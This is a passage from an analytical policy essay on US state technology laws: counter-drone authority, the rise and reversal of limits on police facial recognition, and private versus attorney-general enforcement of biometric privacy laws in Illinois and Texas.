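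Congress granted the governors' request in December 2025 with the Safer Skies Act, which lets trained state and local officers detect, track and disable drones that pose a credible threat. South Dakota soon authorised action against drones flying illegally over prisons, jails and military sites, and Idaho passed a similar law. Indiana's more cautious law takes effect only once federal law permits such action, and it limits officers to tactics that federal law allows.

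The new power comes with federal conditions. An interim federal rule makes an FBI centre in Huntsville, Alabama, the only body that can certify officers to disable drones, though the rule allows the US attorney general to approve other sites. As of July 2026 the centre had trained people from only 46 agencies, according to *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber, a business group, wants more protection for infrastructure and thinks a single training site is a bottleneck.

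State officials share this concern. In October 2026 a bipartisan group of 29 governors asked for more training (Walsh, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*, 2026). Equipment has been less of an obstacle. In July the Federal Communications Commission waived its usual approval process for listed counter-drone devices (sUAS News, *FCC Takes Quick Action to Support Implementation of SAFER SKIES Act*, 2026).

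It is hard to tell how much the New Jersey sightings influenced the state laws of 2026. Klein and Williams instead emphasise the Safer Skies Act, the football World Cup and the country's 250th anniversary celebrations. Eleven states and the District of Columbia received a combined $250 million in federal money to counter drones at these events. The sightings may have helped persuade Congress, but governors also had more ordinary reasons to ask for help, such as drones near infrastructure.

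In November 2026 the US Department of Transportation announced a process for federal agencies to jointly evaluate and deploy counter-drone technology while limiting the risk to other aircraft. More than a million drones were registered with the FAA as of December 2024, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026), and most drone flights are legal. Officers therefore have to distinguish dangerous drones from those making deliveries or flown by hobbyists. States could not make that distinction simply by banning flights.

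### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

The FAA still generally requires someone to keep a drone in view, unless it grants a waiver for a particular operation. Its proposed Part 108 rule would let qualified operators routinely fly drones out of sight. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, the think tank CSIS expects the change to help with deliveries, farming, emergency response and inspections of infrastructure that stretches for miles.

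Congress gave the FAA until September 2024 to propose the Part 108 rule, but the FAA did not publish the proposal until August 2025. The final rule was due on 7 December 2026. It was still under White House review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

Part of the difficulty is deciding which aircraft must give way. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to these drones in some circumstances, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on this issue in January 2026, and government auditors later found gaps in its plans for preventing collisions. A state could hardly settle such questions, because aircraft would then face different right-of-way rules on each side of a border.

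If long-distance drone flights became routine, more people would see delivery drones above their homes and might ask their legislators to limit noise, cameras or flight paths. States could still punish a company that used its cameras to spy on residents. But a state law that kept drones away from houses would directly affect delivery routes, and the Airline Deregulation Act could preempt it for companies with federal authority to carry goods between states.

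## Why were some limits on police facial recognition reversed while others lasted?

States can limit their own officers' use of facial recognition with little risk of preemption, as they can with police drones, and Congress has set no general rules. Whether these limits lasted therefore depended mostly on the states and cities that passed them. They tended to reverse broad bans within a year or two, but have mostly kept laws that let police, under certain conditions, use the technology to look for suspects in serious crimes. Virginia is an exception, because its conditional law expired in July 2026 and an older near-ban took effect again.

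### How a face search works and goes wrong

Detectives usually start with a picture of someone they cannot name, such as a frame from a shop's security camera. Software turns the face into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces in a database, often of mugshots or driving licence photos. It then lists the most similar faces for a person to review (Security Industry Association, *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology*, 2025). If the suspect is not in the database, all the listed faces belong to other people.

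Police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a 2018 theft from a watch store after a facial recognition search based on grainy footage wrongly identified him. In a 2022 debate, Virginia state delegate Marcia Price said that when Williams denied the theft, an officer replied, "Well, the computer said you did" (Insurance Journal, 2022). Laperruque's *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025) identifies Williams as the first person known to have gone to jail because of a facial recognition error.

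Studies had also found that the software was worse at identifying Black people, and the Black Lives Matter protests strengthened the case for limits, according to a 2022 Reuters report in Carrier Management. By May 2021, at least seven states and nearly two dozen cities had limited government use of the technology. But police had also used it to solve homicides and catch human traffickers, according to The Star's *US states push back against use of facial recognition by police* (2021), so the limits could hamper such investigations.

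Civil-liberties groups also object to facial recognition that works accurately. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Guariglia (2025) argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that the technology is too dangerous for police to use even if it is fully accurate. For example, a perfect system would make it easier to identify everyone at a protest. Improving the software therefore strengthens this objection, even though it weakens the one based on wrongful arrests.

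### Virginia's two reversals

The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 537* (2021) barred local and campus police from buying or deploying facial recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it. The State Police were exempt and could still compare photos with a mugshot database.

Virginia's near-ban on police facial recognition lasted a year. The software's makers had little say in the process that passed it, but their lobbyists were prepared in 2022, Carrier Management reports. Clearview AI, which searches photos collected from social media, hired six lobbyists, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*. Members of both parties voted to replace the ban. Lashrecse Aird, who had led the campaign for it as a state delegate, said the companies wanted a model for defeating bans across the country.

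New evidence on the software's accuracy at the time was mixed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, had found large improvements across the industry. In April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security published tests that showed little difference between skin tones. That month another federal agency reported that major tools had disproportionately failed to match African Americans.

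The replacement law, the Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022), listed fourteen permitted uses, ranging from identifying a person reasonably suspected of a crime to identifying a dead body. Police could not use the technology to track a known person through public places in real time or cite a face match as probable cause in a warrant application. An operator who ran a search for an unlisted purpose committed a misdemeanour, and a second violation meant dismissal.

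The software also had to score at least 98 percent in a NIST test, with little variation by race or gender. The industry emphasized this requirement. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) pointed out that no other state had one.

The test was less demanding than it sounds, because the law required a score of 98 percent on only one relevant set of images. State officials asked for more, according to the Virginia Department of General Services (2025), but software could still qualify on its one-to-one results alone. A one-to-one test checks whether two photos show the same person, which is easier than finding a stranger in a large database. Os Keyes of the University of Washington compared such testing to fighting police brutality by checking that the gun isn't racist. A laboratory score doesn't show what an officer will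 do with the result.

Virginia's 2022 law was due to expire on 1 July 2026. Before then, the state's Department of Criminal Justice Services had to analyse how police were using the technology and recommend improvements. Its report, *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025), made no recommendations because no police department had reported any use in 2023 or 2024. California's cloning committee, by contrast, had given legislators advice to act on before a deadline.

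Virginia legislators apparently let the law lapse. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), an official summary for police and prosecutors, lists it among the acts expiring that year. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* shows that the 2021 near-ban has returned for campus police. It has presumably returned for local police too, because the expired law had amended the rules for both.

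The expiry had the opposite effect on the State Police, who no longer have to follow a list of permitted uses or publish their search figures. The 2022 law had set those rules in the only section on their use of facial recognition, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, which expired with the rest. This may not matter much for now, because the agency stopped using its software in March 2024, and the Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2024* (2025) recorded no searches that year.

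### Vermont, California and New Orleans

Vermont banned nearly all police use of facial recognition in 2020. A year later, legislators made an exception for investigating child sex crimes, where leaving a suspect unidentified is hardest to defend, but kept the rest of the ban.

California's 2019 law was narrower. It barred police from using facial recognition on body cameras and other mobile devices, but state senators made it expire in January 2023. Police resisted the ACLU's attempt to make the ban permanent, at a time when news of smash-and-grab robberies was making legislators more sympathetic to police. Jennifer Jones, an ACLU lawyer, accused police departments of "exploiting people's fears" to gain power. The ban expired, and California now has no statewide rule specific to body cameras, according to the Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial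 recognition*.

New Orleans's ban on police use of facial recognition took effect in 2021. Homicide reports over two years were 67 percent higher than in the previous two, and the police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, asked the city council to repeal the ban. Ten national organisations urged the council to strengthen it instead, citing the risk of wrongful arrests. In 2022 the council allowed police to use facial recognition to search for suspects in violent crimes.

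By July 2022 the movement for bans had stalled, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States*. States kept passing laws, but the later ones mostly set conditions on police use.

### Conditional laws

Maine already had a law of this kind. Its supporters negotiated it with the state police, and the legislature passed it unanimously in 2021. It restricts most government use of facial recognition but lets police request a search when they have probable cause in a serious case. Laperruque listed it as still in force at the end of 2024.

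Laperruque counted 15 states with limits on police use at that time. The Security Industry Association counted 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions with facial recognition laws in December 2025. The totals differ at least partly because Laperruque included New Jersey, where the limit came from a court ruling. Virginia's reversal in 2026 should not change either figure, because one restriction replaced another.

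The table compares five of the conditional laws. It follows Laperruque's survey, except that Carrier Management is the source for Washington's testing rule.

| State | Warrant, court order or probable cause | Serious crimes only | Notice to defendants | Match cannot be sole basis for arrest | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the agency itself |
| Maine | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
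| Montana | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Utah | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maryland | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Montana in 2023 and Utah in 2024 became the first states to require a warrant for police facial recognition. Laperruque, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, thinks this would hinder police little, because their most useful searches start with a picture of somebody committing a crime, and the picture supplies probable cause. On this view, a warrant rule would mainly stop police from identifying people at a protest or outside a mosque. The argument is persuasive when police have a clear image of a robbery, but less so when the camera caught only a man walking away from the scene and detectives want his name to find out whether he was involved.

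*The Face of Criminality* (Jones 2026) also recommends a warrant requirement, partly in response to wrongful arrests. New York police, for example, arrested Trevis Williams for flashing a woman, although he was eight inches taller than the culprit and had been twelve miles away. But requiring a warrant to search a database does little to prevent this kind of mistake. In Robert Williams's case, Detroit police had footage of a shoplifting and could probably have obtained a warrant to identify the thief, but they were wrong to trust the search result. Limiting facial recognition to serious crimes might have spared him.

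Seven states tried to address misplaced trust in face matches by forbidding arrests based solely on a match. Police can easily satisfy this rule without independent evidence. If an officer shows the matching photo to a witness who agrees that it looks like the culprit, the arrest rests on two pieces of evidence, even though the second depends on the first. In one documented case, a New York officer asked a witness to confirm a single photo from a face search.

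Williams's lawsuit against Detroit led to a 2024 settlement with stricter rules. Police must find other evidence before they put a person identified by facial recognition in a photo lineup. They must use a different photo from the one the software returned, and they may not tell the witness about the match. The Royal Examiner describes Detroit's rules as among the strictest in the country.

Maryland's 2024 law left it to the state police to write a model policy. The ACLU of Maryland would have preferred a ban, but in August 2024 it wrote to the state police arguing that a facial recognition "lineup" should not be enough to establish probable cause.

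Defendants can challenge a bad match only if they know about it, and police usually hide their use of facial recognition. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled in *New Jersey v. Arteaga* that defendants have a right to be told about it. They may then learn that the original image was poor, that police had altered it, or that the software had also suggested other people. Montana and Maryland wrote similar notice requirements into their laws.

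Utah's warrant rule does not apply at airports, courthouses, public schools or critical infrastructure, or when police have documented grounds to suspect that a particular person is about to commit a violent felony. Laperruque warns that these exceptions could let police scan whole crowds, where mistakes are more likely and most of the people scanned are not suspects.

### Did police follow the rules?

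Virginia has the most detailed evidence. After finding no reports of use, the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services surveyed 199 local and campus police departments in 2025 and analysed 154 responses. Three departments said they had used facial recognition in 2023 or 2024. Two had withheld their figures to protect ongoing investigations, as the law allowed. The third had not known it had to report.

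The other 151 departments said they had not used facial recognition. Of the 132 that had never considered it, 67 cited a lack of money and 57 said the idea had not come up. Only eight mentioned difficulty complying with the state's policy or reporting rules, though one chief complained about spending tax money on "unknown moves by the legislature".

The survey probably misses some use of facial recognition. Thirty-five departments did not respond, and any department that had broken the rules had a reason not to admit it. One department said it did not need its own system because "we have access through partner agencies".

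Police can also get around local bans by asking partner agencies to run searches for them. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that police in Austin and San Francisco had done this after their cities banned the technology. Virginia's near-ban may have the same weakness, because it stops local police from buying or deploying a system but doesn't address asking someone else to use one.

A more serious case came to light in May 2025, when The Washington Post reported that New Orleans police had for about two years been receiving live alerts from facial recognition cameras run by a private organisation, Project NOLA. That January, Laperruque had written that there were no documented cases of American police scanning crowds for faces. The city's 2022 rules allowed searches for particular suspects, not continuous scanning of everyone who walked past a camera. The police had paused the alerts shortly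 before the story appeared.

The New Orleans council had asked for reports on police use of facial recognition, but it was journalists who exposed the scanning. Outside auditors had similarly found the gaps in the federal weather modification reports.

Nobody appears to have prosecuted an officer under a state or city facial recognition law. Virginia's misdemeanour penalty was unlikely to lead to prosecutions while almost no police department reported any searches. Private lawsuits have had more effect, at least in Detroit, but they start only after police have arrested the wrong person.

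Such arrests have continued. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes officers in Florida who treated possible matches as probable cause when they should have investigated further. Virginia's 2022 law forbade treating a match as probable cause. Laperruque's survey did not list Florida among the states with limits.

### Why some laws lasted

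Rising crime is the most common explanation for the reversals. It may explain why police got a more sympathetic hearing in 2022, but it does not explain why some states changed their laws and others did not. The explanation fits New Orleans well, and rising crime made a ban harder to renew in California. But homicides rose across much of the country in 2020 and 2021, and Maine passed its limits during that increase. Vermont made only one exception to its ban.

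Virginia's experience also raises doubts about how much the police needed the change. Its legislators lifted the ban partly to help with investigations, but hardly any department then used the software. The companies that sold it had a more obvious interest in lifting the ban. Police customers became even more important to Clearview in May 2022, when it settled a privacy lawsuit by agreeing not to sell its main system to private companies in the United States.

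Another explanation is that laws last when the police help to write them. Maine's experience supports this, since the state police had already accepted the law's terms and had less reason to seek repeal. Virginia's 2021 law also had broad support from both parties, but that did not protect it. In West Lafayette, Indiana, proposals for a ban failed twice in six months. Their sponsor, city councillor David Sanders, thought concern about police morale was "dominating people's reactions".

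But Virginia's 2022 law lapsed even though industry and many legislators supported it. Broad agreement may protect a law from repeal without giving anyone a reason to renew it. Few Virginia police departments depended on the software, so few had much to lose when the near-ban returned.

The best explanation is that some laws banned police use while others set conditions on it. Police value facial recognition most for identifying an unknown suspect from a photo, and the bans in Virginia, Vermont and New Orleans all prevented this. Each unsolved serious crime gave opponents of the bans a new argument for repeal. Maine and Montana let police run that search if they meet certain conditions, so an unsolved crime there is a weaker argument against the law.

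Several of the conditional laws are recent, however, so opponents have had less time to undo them. Some bans have also survived. Oregon's 2017 ban on facial recognition in police body cameras was still in force at the end of 2024, as was a similar ban in New Hampshire. These bans do little to hinder the police, because detectives can still search for a suspect using other images.

California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras was much like Oregon's, yet it ended after three years. The clearest difference is that California's ban had an expiry date, so its supporters had to win a new vote to keep it, at a time when shop thefts were in the news. Supporters of Oregon's ban only had to prevent a repeal. In Virginia, the expiry date was instead on the law that let police use the software, so they lost that permission when it expired.

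Some legislators still prefer to ban the technology first and decide on exceptions later. In September 2026 members of Congress revived a bill that would stop federal agencies from using biometric surveillance without explicit permission from Congress (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Virginia's 2021 law worked the same way. In New Jersey, the sponsors of new bills want to find out how police use facial recognition before deciding what to restrict (Janoski, 2026, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*). Virginia's survey suggests that they should also find out which searches police ask other agencies to run.

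## Who enforced the biometric privacy laws, and what did that change?

Companies also scan faces and fingerprints, and three states regulated this before any American city banned police from using facial recognition. Illinois passed its law in 2008, a Texas law took effect in 2009, and Washington followed in 2017. The laws cover biometric identifiers, which are body measurements, such as face geometry or a fingerprint, that can identify a person. Individuals can sue a company that breaks the Illinois law, but only the state attorney general can sue under the Texas and Washington laws.

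Individuals enforced the Illinois law far more often than Texas officials enforced theirs. By January 2019, hundreds of Illinois suits were pending and Texas had not yet brought one. But private enforcement exposed ordinary employers to unreasonably large damages until legislators intervened. When Texas later sued Facebook's parent company, it recovered more money than Illinois residents had from the same company.

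### What the three laws require

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) while companies were still trying out biometric technology. According to the Act's findings, firms had chosen Chicago and other places in the state to test finger-scan payments at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. Legislators noted that people can change a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint, and they admitted that nobody fully knew what the technology would lead to.

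The act gives a private company four main duties:

1. It must publish a written policy on how long it keeps biometric data. It has to destroy the data once it no longer needs them for their original purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.
2. Before collecting anything, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long.
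3. It must then get a written release from the person. Since August 2024 an electronic signature has been enough.
4. Afterwards it must protect the data with reasonable care. It may never sell them, and it may share them only with consent or for a few listed reasons, such as a warrant.

Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. People who lost more than that can claim their actual losses instead. Those who win can also recover reasonable lawyers' fees. The act exempts government agencies and contractors working for them, so it does not stop police from using facial recognition.

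The Texas law, in the state's *Business and Commerce Code*, imposes similar duties, but consent does not have to be in writing and companies do not have to publish a policy. Its maximum penalty is much higher, at $25,000 per violation.

Washington's law is far weaker than either. The Washington State Legislature's *Biometric Identifiers* (2017) lets a company choose among giving notice, getting consent and offering a way to opt out. Even this rule applies only if the company wants to pass the data on for marketing unrelated to the original transaction, so an employer can use fingerprints to record working hours without doing any of the three.

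| | Illinois | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before collecting data | Written notice and written release | Notice and consent | Notice, consent or an opt-out, for unrelated marketing only |
| Public retention policy | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for destroying data | When the purpose ends, or three years after last contact | One year after the purpose ends | When no longer reasonably necessary |
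| Face data taken from photos | Covered, according to several courts | Covered, according to the attorney general | Not covered |
| Who can sue | Anyone aggrieved | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Amount per violation | $1,000 or $5,000, or actual losses | Up to $25,000 | Set by the state's consumer protection act |

Illinois and Texas are similar enough to compare, but Washington's law would probably not have covered the face-tagging feature that Facebook was sued over in the other two states. If Washington's attorney general has done little enforcement, the law's narrow duties may explain that just as well as the choice of enforcer does.

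### From a season pass to a $650 million settlement

Even in Illinois, enforcement took years to begin. Few people seem to have used the act before 2015, when Facebook users sued over software that scanned faces in photos and suggested whom to tag. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *Washington's New Biometric Privacy Law* (2017) that the Illinois act had produced numerous class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone the company treated in the same way. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $1,000, but a lawyer has good reason to take a case that combines a million such claims.

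Companies argued that people who had suffered no harm could not sue. The case that settled the question began in 2014, when 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach visited a Six Flags amusement park in Gurnee, Illinois, on a school trip. He had to scan his thumb to collect a season pass his mother had bought online. The park did not ask for her written consent or explain how long it would keep the print, and it kept his data even though he never went back.

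There was no sign that anyone had stolen or misused Alexander's print, so an appeals court held that he could not sue over a merely "technical" violation. The Supreme Court of Illinois unanimously disagreed in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entm't Corp* (2019). It reasoned that a person is "aggrieved" when someone invades their legal rights, and the act had given Alexander a right to control his biometric data. The court said legislators wanted to prevent harm that nobody could undo, so it made no sense to make people wait for that harm before suing. It also pointed out that the act provided no other means of enforcement.

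According to the law firm Balch & Bingham's *Illinois Supreme Court Finds Actual Harm Unnecessary for Standing* (2019), the ruling could affect hundreds of pending cases. Plaintiffs only had to show that the company had collected the data without the required paperwork, so they did not face the causation problem that had defeated almost everyone who sued over cloud seeding.

The court added that compliance "should not be difficult". It is easy for an amusement park, which can hand a parent a form, but harder for a photo service. *Illinois Supreme Court Authorizes Biometric Lawsuits Without Any Allegation of Harm* (2019), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that an online service has no practical way to get consent from people who appear in someone else's pictures. Such a service may have to choose between breaking the law and turning off its biometric feature.

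Facebook paid $650 million to settle the Illinois case in 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *Texas Sues Facebook Parent Meta Over Facial Recognition* (2022).

### What counts as one violation?

The act set damages "for each violation" but did not explain how to count violations when a company scans the same finger every day. Latrina Cothron, who worked for the hamburger chain White Castle, had to scan her fingerprint to use a company computer system. People have five years to sue under the act, and White Castle argued that Cothron had sued too late because her five years had started with the first scan.

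In February 2023 the Supreme Court of Illinois ruled for Cothron by four votes to three, holding that a new claim arises with every scan (Illinois State Bar Association, *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc*, 2023). There was good reason for this reading, because if only the first scan counted, an employer who avoided a lawsuit for five years could go on scanning the same workers without their consent.

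The problem was its possible effect on damages. If a company's 100 employees each scan a finger four times a day, 250 days a year, they make 500,000 scans in five years.

| | Counted per scan | Counted per person |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent violation ($1,000) | $500 million | $100,000 |
| Intentional or reckless violation ($5,000) | $2.5 billion | $500,000 |

Few companies with 100 employees could pay even the smaller of the per-scan figures. White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion.

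The dissenting judges thought legislators could not have wanted this. They warned that workers would have a reason to delay suing while the damages grew, according to Business Law Today's *That's a Super-Sized Sack of Sliders*. The majority replied that judges had discretion over damages and that nothing in the act suggested legislators intended to destroy businesses. It asked legislators to clarify what they wanted. In July 2023 the court refused to rehear the case, over a dissent that the Washington Legal Foundation later circulated in *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023).

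White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, less than a thousandth of its own estimate. The estimate still mattered, because a company that faces even a small risk of bankruptcy will pay a lot to avoid a trial. In JD Supra's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, defence lawyers complained that plaintiffs used the threat of "annihilative damages" to inflate their demands.

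### The 2024 amendment and the older claims

Illinois legislators limited the damages in August 2024. If a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method, that person is now entitled to "at most, one recovery". A similar limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. In the example, the employer would owe $100,000 for collecting fingerprints negligently. It might owe another $100,000 if it had also sent them to a payroll company without consent, because that breaks a different rule.

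The legislators did not change the court's rule on when claims arise, so a worker can presumably still sue over a recent scan even if the first one took place ten years ago. The legislation therefore prevents ruinous damages without letting long-standing violators escape liability.

The amendment did not mention pending suits. Several state courts and at least three federal trial courts decided that it did not apply to those suits, according to the defence lawyers' article on Mondaq. One federal judge thought the difference between one injury and more than a thousand was clearly substantive, and under Illinois law substantive changes do not normally apply retroactively.

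The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, took the opposite view in April 2026 in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that the railway had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times as he entered and left its sites. At $5,000 a scan, he could have claimed $7.5 million. The court noted that legislators had changed only the section on remedies, not the companies' duties. Illinois courts treat changes to remedies as procedural and apply procedural changes to pending cases. Clay can now recover at most $5,000 for the collection of his fingerprints, unless he proves larger losses.

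The plaintiffs argued that the limit removes a company's financial reason to stop once it has broken the law. The court replied that every change to damages affects behaviour, which does not really answer the argument. Under the limit, the thousandth unlawful scan adds nothing to the damages. However, a company that keeps going after a complaint risks being found reckless by a judge, which multiplies the damages by five. A judge can also order it to stop.

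Illinois's own courts have the final say, because the Seventh Circuit was only predicting how they would interpret a state law. No Illinois appellate court had addressed the issue when the law firm Thompson Coburn wrote *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*. The ruling could also move some cases to state court, because it reduces the amount of money at stake, and federal courts can hear many of these suits only if that amount is large enough. Lawyers nevertheless expect settlements to shrink, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

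Smaller damages have not ended the litigation. Bilyk (2026), in *State contractor exemption doesn't shield UP from truckers' IL fingerprint scan suit*, reports that potentially thousands of drivers can go ahead with a class action against Union Pacific, which had tried to rely on the exemption for government contractors.

The limit also doesn't help much when a company has millions of customers. Apple faces a class action over face data in its Photos app, and the business journalist Jamie Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, puts its possible liability at up to $32.5 billion. That equals one $5,000 recovery for each of 6.5 million people. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* that a judge refused to end the case in September 2026, holding that encrypted data in the cloud still count as Apple's.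 But the judge also broke up one of the three classes of plaintiffs, which should reduce the total.

### Thirteen years of silence in Texas

Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the state's law, according to the office's page *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act*. The office brought no cases for thirteen years. It filed its first on 14 February 2022, against Facebook's parent company Meta, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth in *Texas AG Sues Meta Over Collection and Use of Biometric Data*.

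The Texas suit concerned the same tagging feature as the Illinois case. By the time Texas sued, Facebook users in Illinois had won a settlement after years in court, so Texas knew what the feature did and that Meta would pay. Meta had also already announced, in November 2021, that it was shutting the feature down, so the Texas suit was not what stopped the tagging.

The attorney general, Ken Paxton, was also running for re-election. He filed the suit on the first day of early voting in his party's primary and announced it in a town that one of his main challengers represented, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues Facebook's parent company* (2022). This doesn't make the case a bad one, but it does suggest that when only one elected official can sue, the timing may depend on that official's needs as well as the public's.

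The problem of counting violations arises in Texas too. Michigan Public (2022) reports that the complaint accused Facebook of capturing Texans' data "billions of times". One billion violations at $25,000 each would come to $25 trillion. Paxton spoke of hundreds of billions of dollars. Meta said the claims had no merit, but it settled for $1.4 billion in July 2024. Google settled for $1.375 billion in May 2025, in a deal that also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing.

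Meta paid Texas more than twice what it had paid in Illinois, but Texas has far more people, so the settlements come to about $45 per resident in Texas and $51 in Illinois. Users in Illinois and the state government in Texas thus got similar amounts per resident from the same company for the same conduct. The main differences were that the Illinois users sued seven years earlier and that the money went to them and their lawyers, while in Texas it went to the state.

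Texas legislators later narrowed the law. Since January 2026, it has exempted companies that use biometric data to develop or train AI systems, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. Under the law, finding a person's photo online does not count as consent unless that person posted it.

### What companies changed

Meta's decision to end face tagging was the largest change. It came months after the Illinois settlement and applied worldwide. The lawsuit was probably one reason, since the company had just paid $650 million over the feature. But Meta cited wider public concern and the lack of clear rules, and regulators elsewhere were also interested. Nobody outside the company can say how much each reason counted.

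Some companies kept a product out of Illinois. In 2018 Google released a popular feature that matched people's selfies with faces in famous paintings, but it did not work in Illinois or Texas, presumably because Google wanted to avoid both states' laws. If so, the Texas law, which carried a $25,000 penalty, had some effect on a cautious company four years before the state sued anyone under it. It evidently had less effect on Facebook, which offered face tagging in both states.

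Whether a privacy law succeeds when a company withholds a feature depends on what the feature did. Residents who wanted to find a museum portrait that looked like them lost a harmless amusement, which the law treated much like a system for tracking strangers. A nationwide company may also find it cheaper to exclude a state, especially a small one, than to design a consent form for it.

The Illinois act had a more obvious benefit in the case of Clearview AI. The ACLU sued the company under the act for using people's photos without their consent. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling its main system to private companies. It also agreed not to sell to any government body in Illinois for five years, including the police, whom the act itself exempts.

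Clearview could not afford large damages in a separate class action. In 2025 a judge therefore approved a settlement that gave the plaintiffs a 23 percent stake in the company's value, then worth about $52 million, which meant they would gain if the business they had objected to prospered.

The act's effect on employers is harder to assess. Many have probably added consent forms, because a form is far cheaper than a lawsuit. But the act lets an employer make signing a condition of the job, so a worker who objects to the scanner may have to leave. Compliance may therefore change the paperwork more than the scanning. The duty to destroy old data probably helps these workers more than the right to refuse.

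### Did the lawyers benefit most?

Business groups think private enforcement in Illinois has mostly been a way to make money. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform (2026) blames the state's courts for "no-injury lawsuits" and "extraordinary statutory damages". The lawyers in the Facebook case did receive $97.5 million, while users who filed a claim were due at least $345 each.

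That was 15 percent of the settlement, which is not unusual for a class action. The $345 was also more than most users could have got otherwise, as few would have sued alone. Individual users in Texas received nothing directly from the state's settlement with Meta. Texas hired private law firms for that case too, so leaving enforcement to an official did not keep private lawyers out.

The complaint about injuries is more serious. Lawyers who earn a share of the damages will look for violations that are numerous and easy to prove, and these may not be the most harmful ones. Fingerprint time clocks produce many such violations. The employer's records show who scanned and when, and the missing consent form proves the rest. In Cothron and Clay, the courts described no theft of the workers' fingerprints. An attorney general could ignore such cases and concentrate on companies that sell data or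 identify strangers.

Defenders of private lawsuits usually reply that nobody else enforced these laws. The Illinois act gave no official that job, so Texas is the better test. Its attorney general could enforce the state's law but did not do so for thirteen years, during which Facebook ran the same feature in both states. Without the Illinois suits, Texas might have waited even longer to act.

This is a strong argument for letting individuals sue, but not for the damages that Illinois originally allowed. *Rosenbach* made the act enforceable in 2019, four years before the rule that each scan was a separate claim. That rule did little except increase the potential damages. When each person can recover only once, a company with 100 employees still has good reason to use consent forms, and a mistake will no longer bankrupt it.

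A state could also let both individuals and officials sue. A 2023 Texas bill that did not become law would have let any affected individual sue for the existing penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. That is five times the highest fixed sum in Illinois, so a company that scanned its workers daily could have faced even greater liability than White Castle did if each scan counted as a violation.

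## What can a law do if nobody is ever punished under it?

The Texas biometric law went unused for thirteen years, and nobody appears to have faced charges under the bans on cloning or weather modification. Such a law can still have four effects. It may deter people from doing what it forbids. It may express the legislature's position. It may put in place something the state can use later, such as a board, a reporting system or an official with the power to sue. And it may displace better rules by repealing them or making them seem unnecessary.

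One law can have several of these effects at once, and court records will not show which.

### Laws as symbols

In *Symbolic Crusade*, first published in 1963, Gusfield (1986) treated the American campaign against alcohol as a contest for status between social groups. As *Prohibition of Beer in Iceland* summarises the argument, many Americans broke the Prohibition laws and officials enforced them grudgingly, but the laws' mere existence affirmed the rural Protestant way of life as superior. Gusfield contrasted such symbolic laws with instrumental ones, which are meant to control behaviour.

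The Iceland study suggests that one sign of a symbolic law is an obvious failure to enforce it. This sign is useful for judging Prohibition, because people were drinking and the police could have arrested more of them, but not for judging bans on human cloning, because there was nobody to arrest.

The political scientist Murray Edelman was more suspicious of symbols. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), he distinguished an interest in resources, such as money or freedom to act, from an interest in symbols that suggest somebody has suppressed a threat. A law on monopolies might satisfy voters who want reassurance, while companies go on bargaining over what they will actually lose under it. Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010) quotes Edelman's later claim that this reassurance lets organised groups take more than they could have without the law. He thought federal broadcasting regulators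 talked most about public service when they were letting owners buy up more of a local market.

In the Econlib post, Arnold Kling applied the theory to a new federal agency for consumer finance. He expected the agency to reassure the public while banks kept the real benefits. One reader objected that banks would not bother to fight a purely symbolic agency, and another replied that the fight might be for show.

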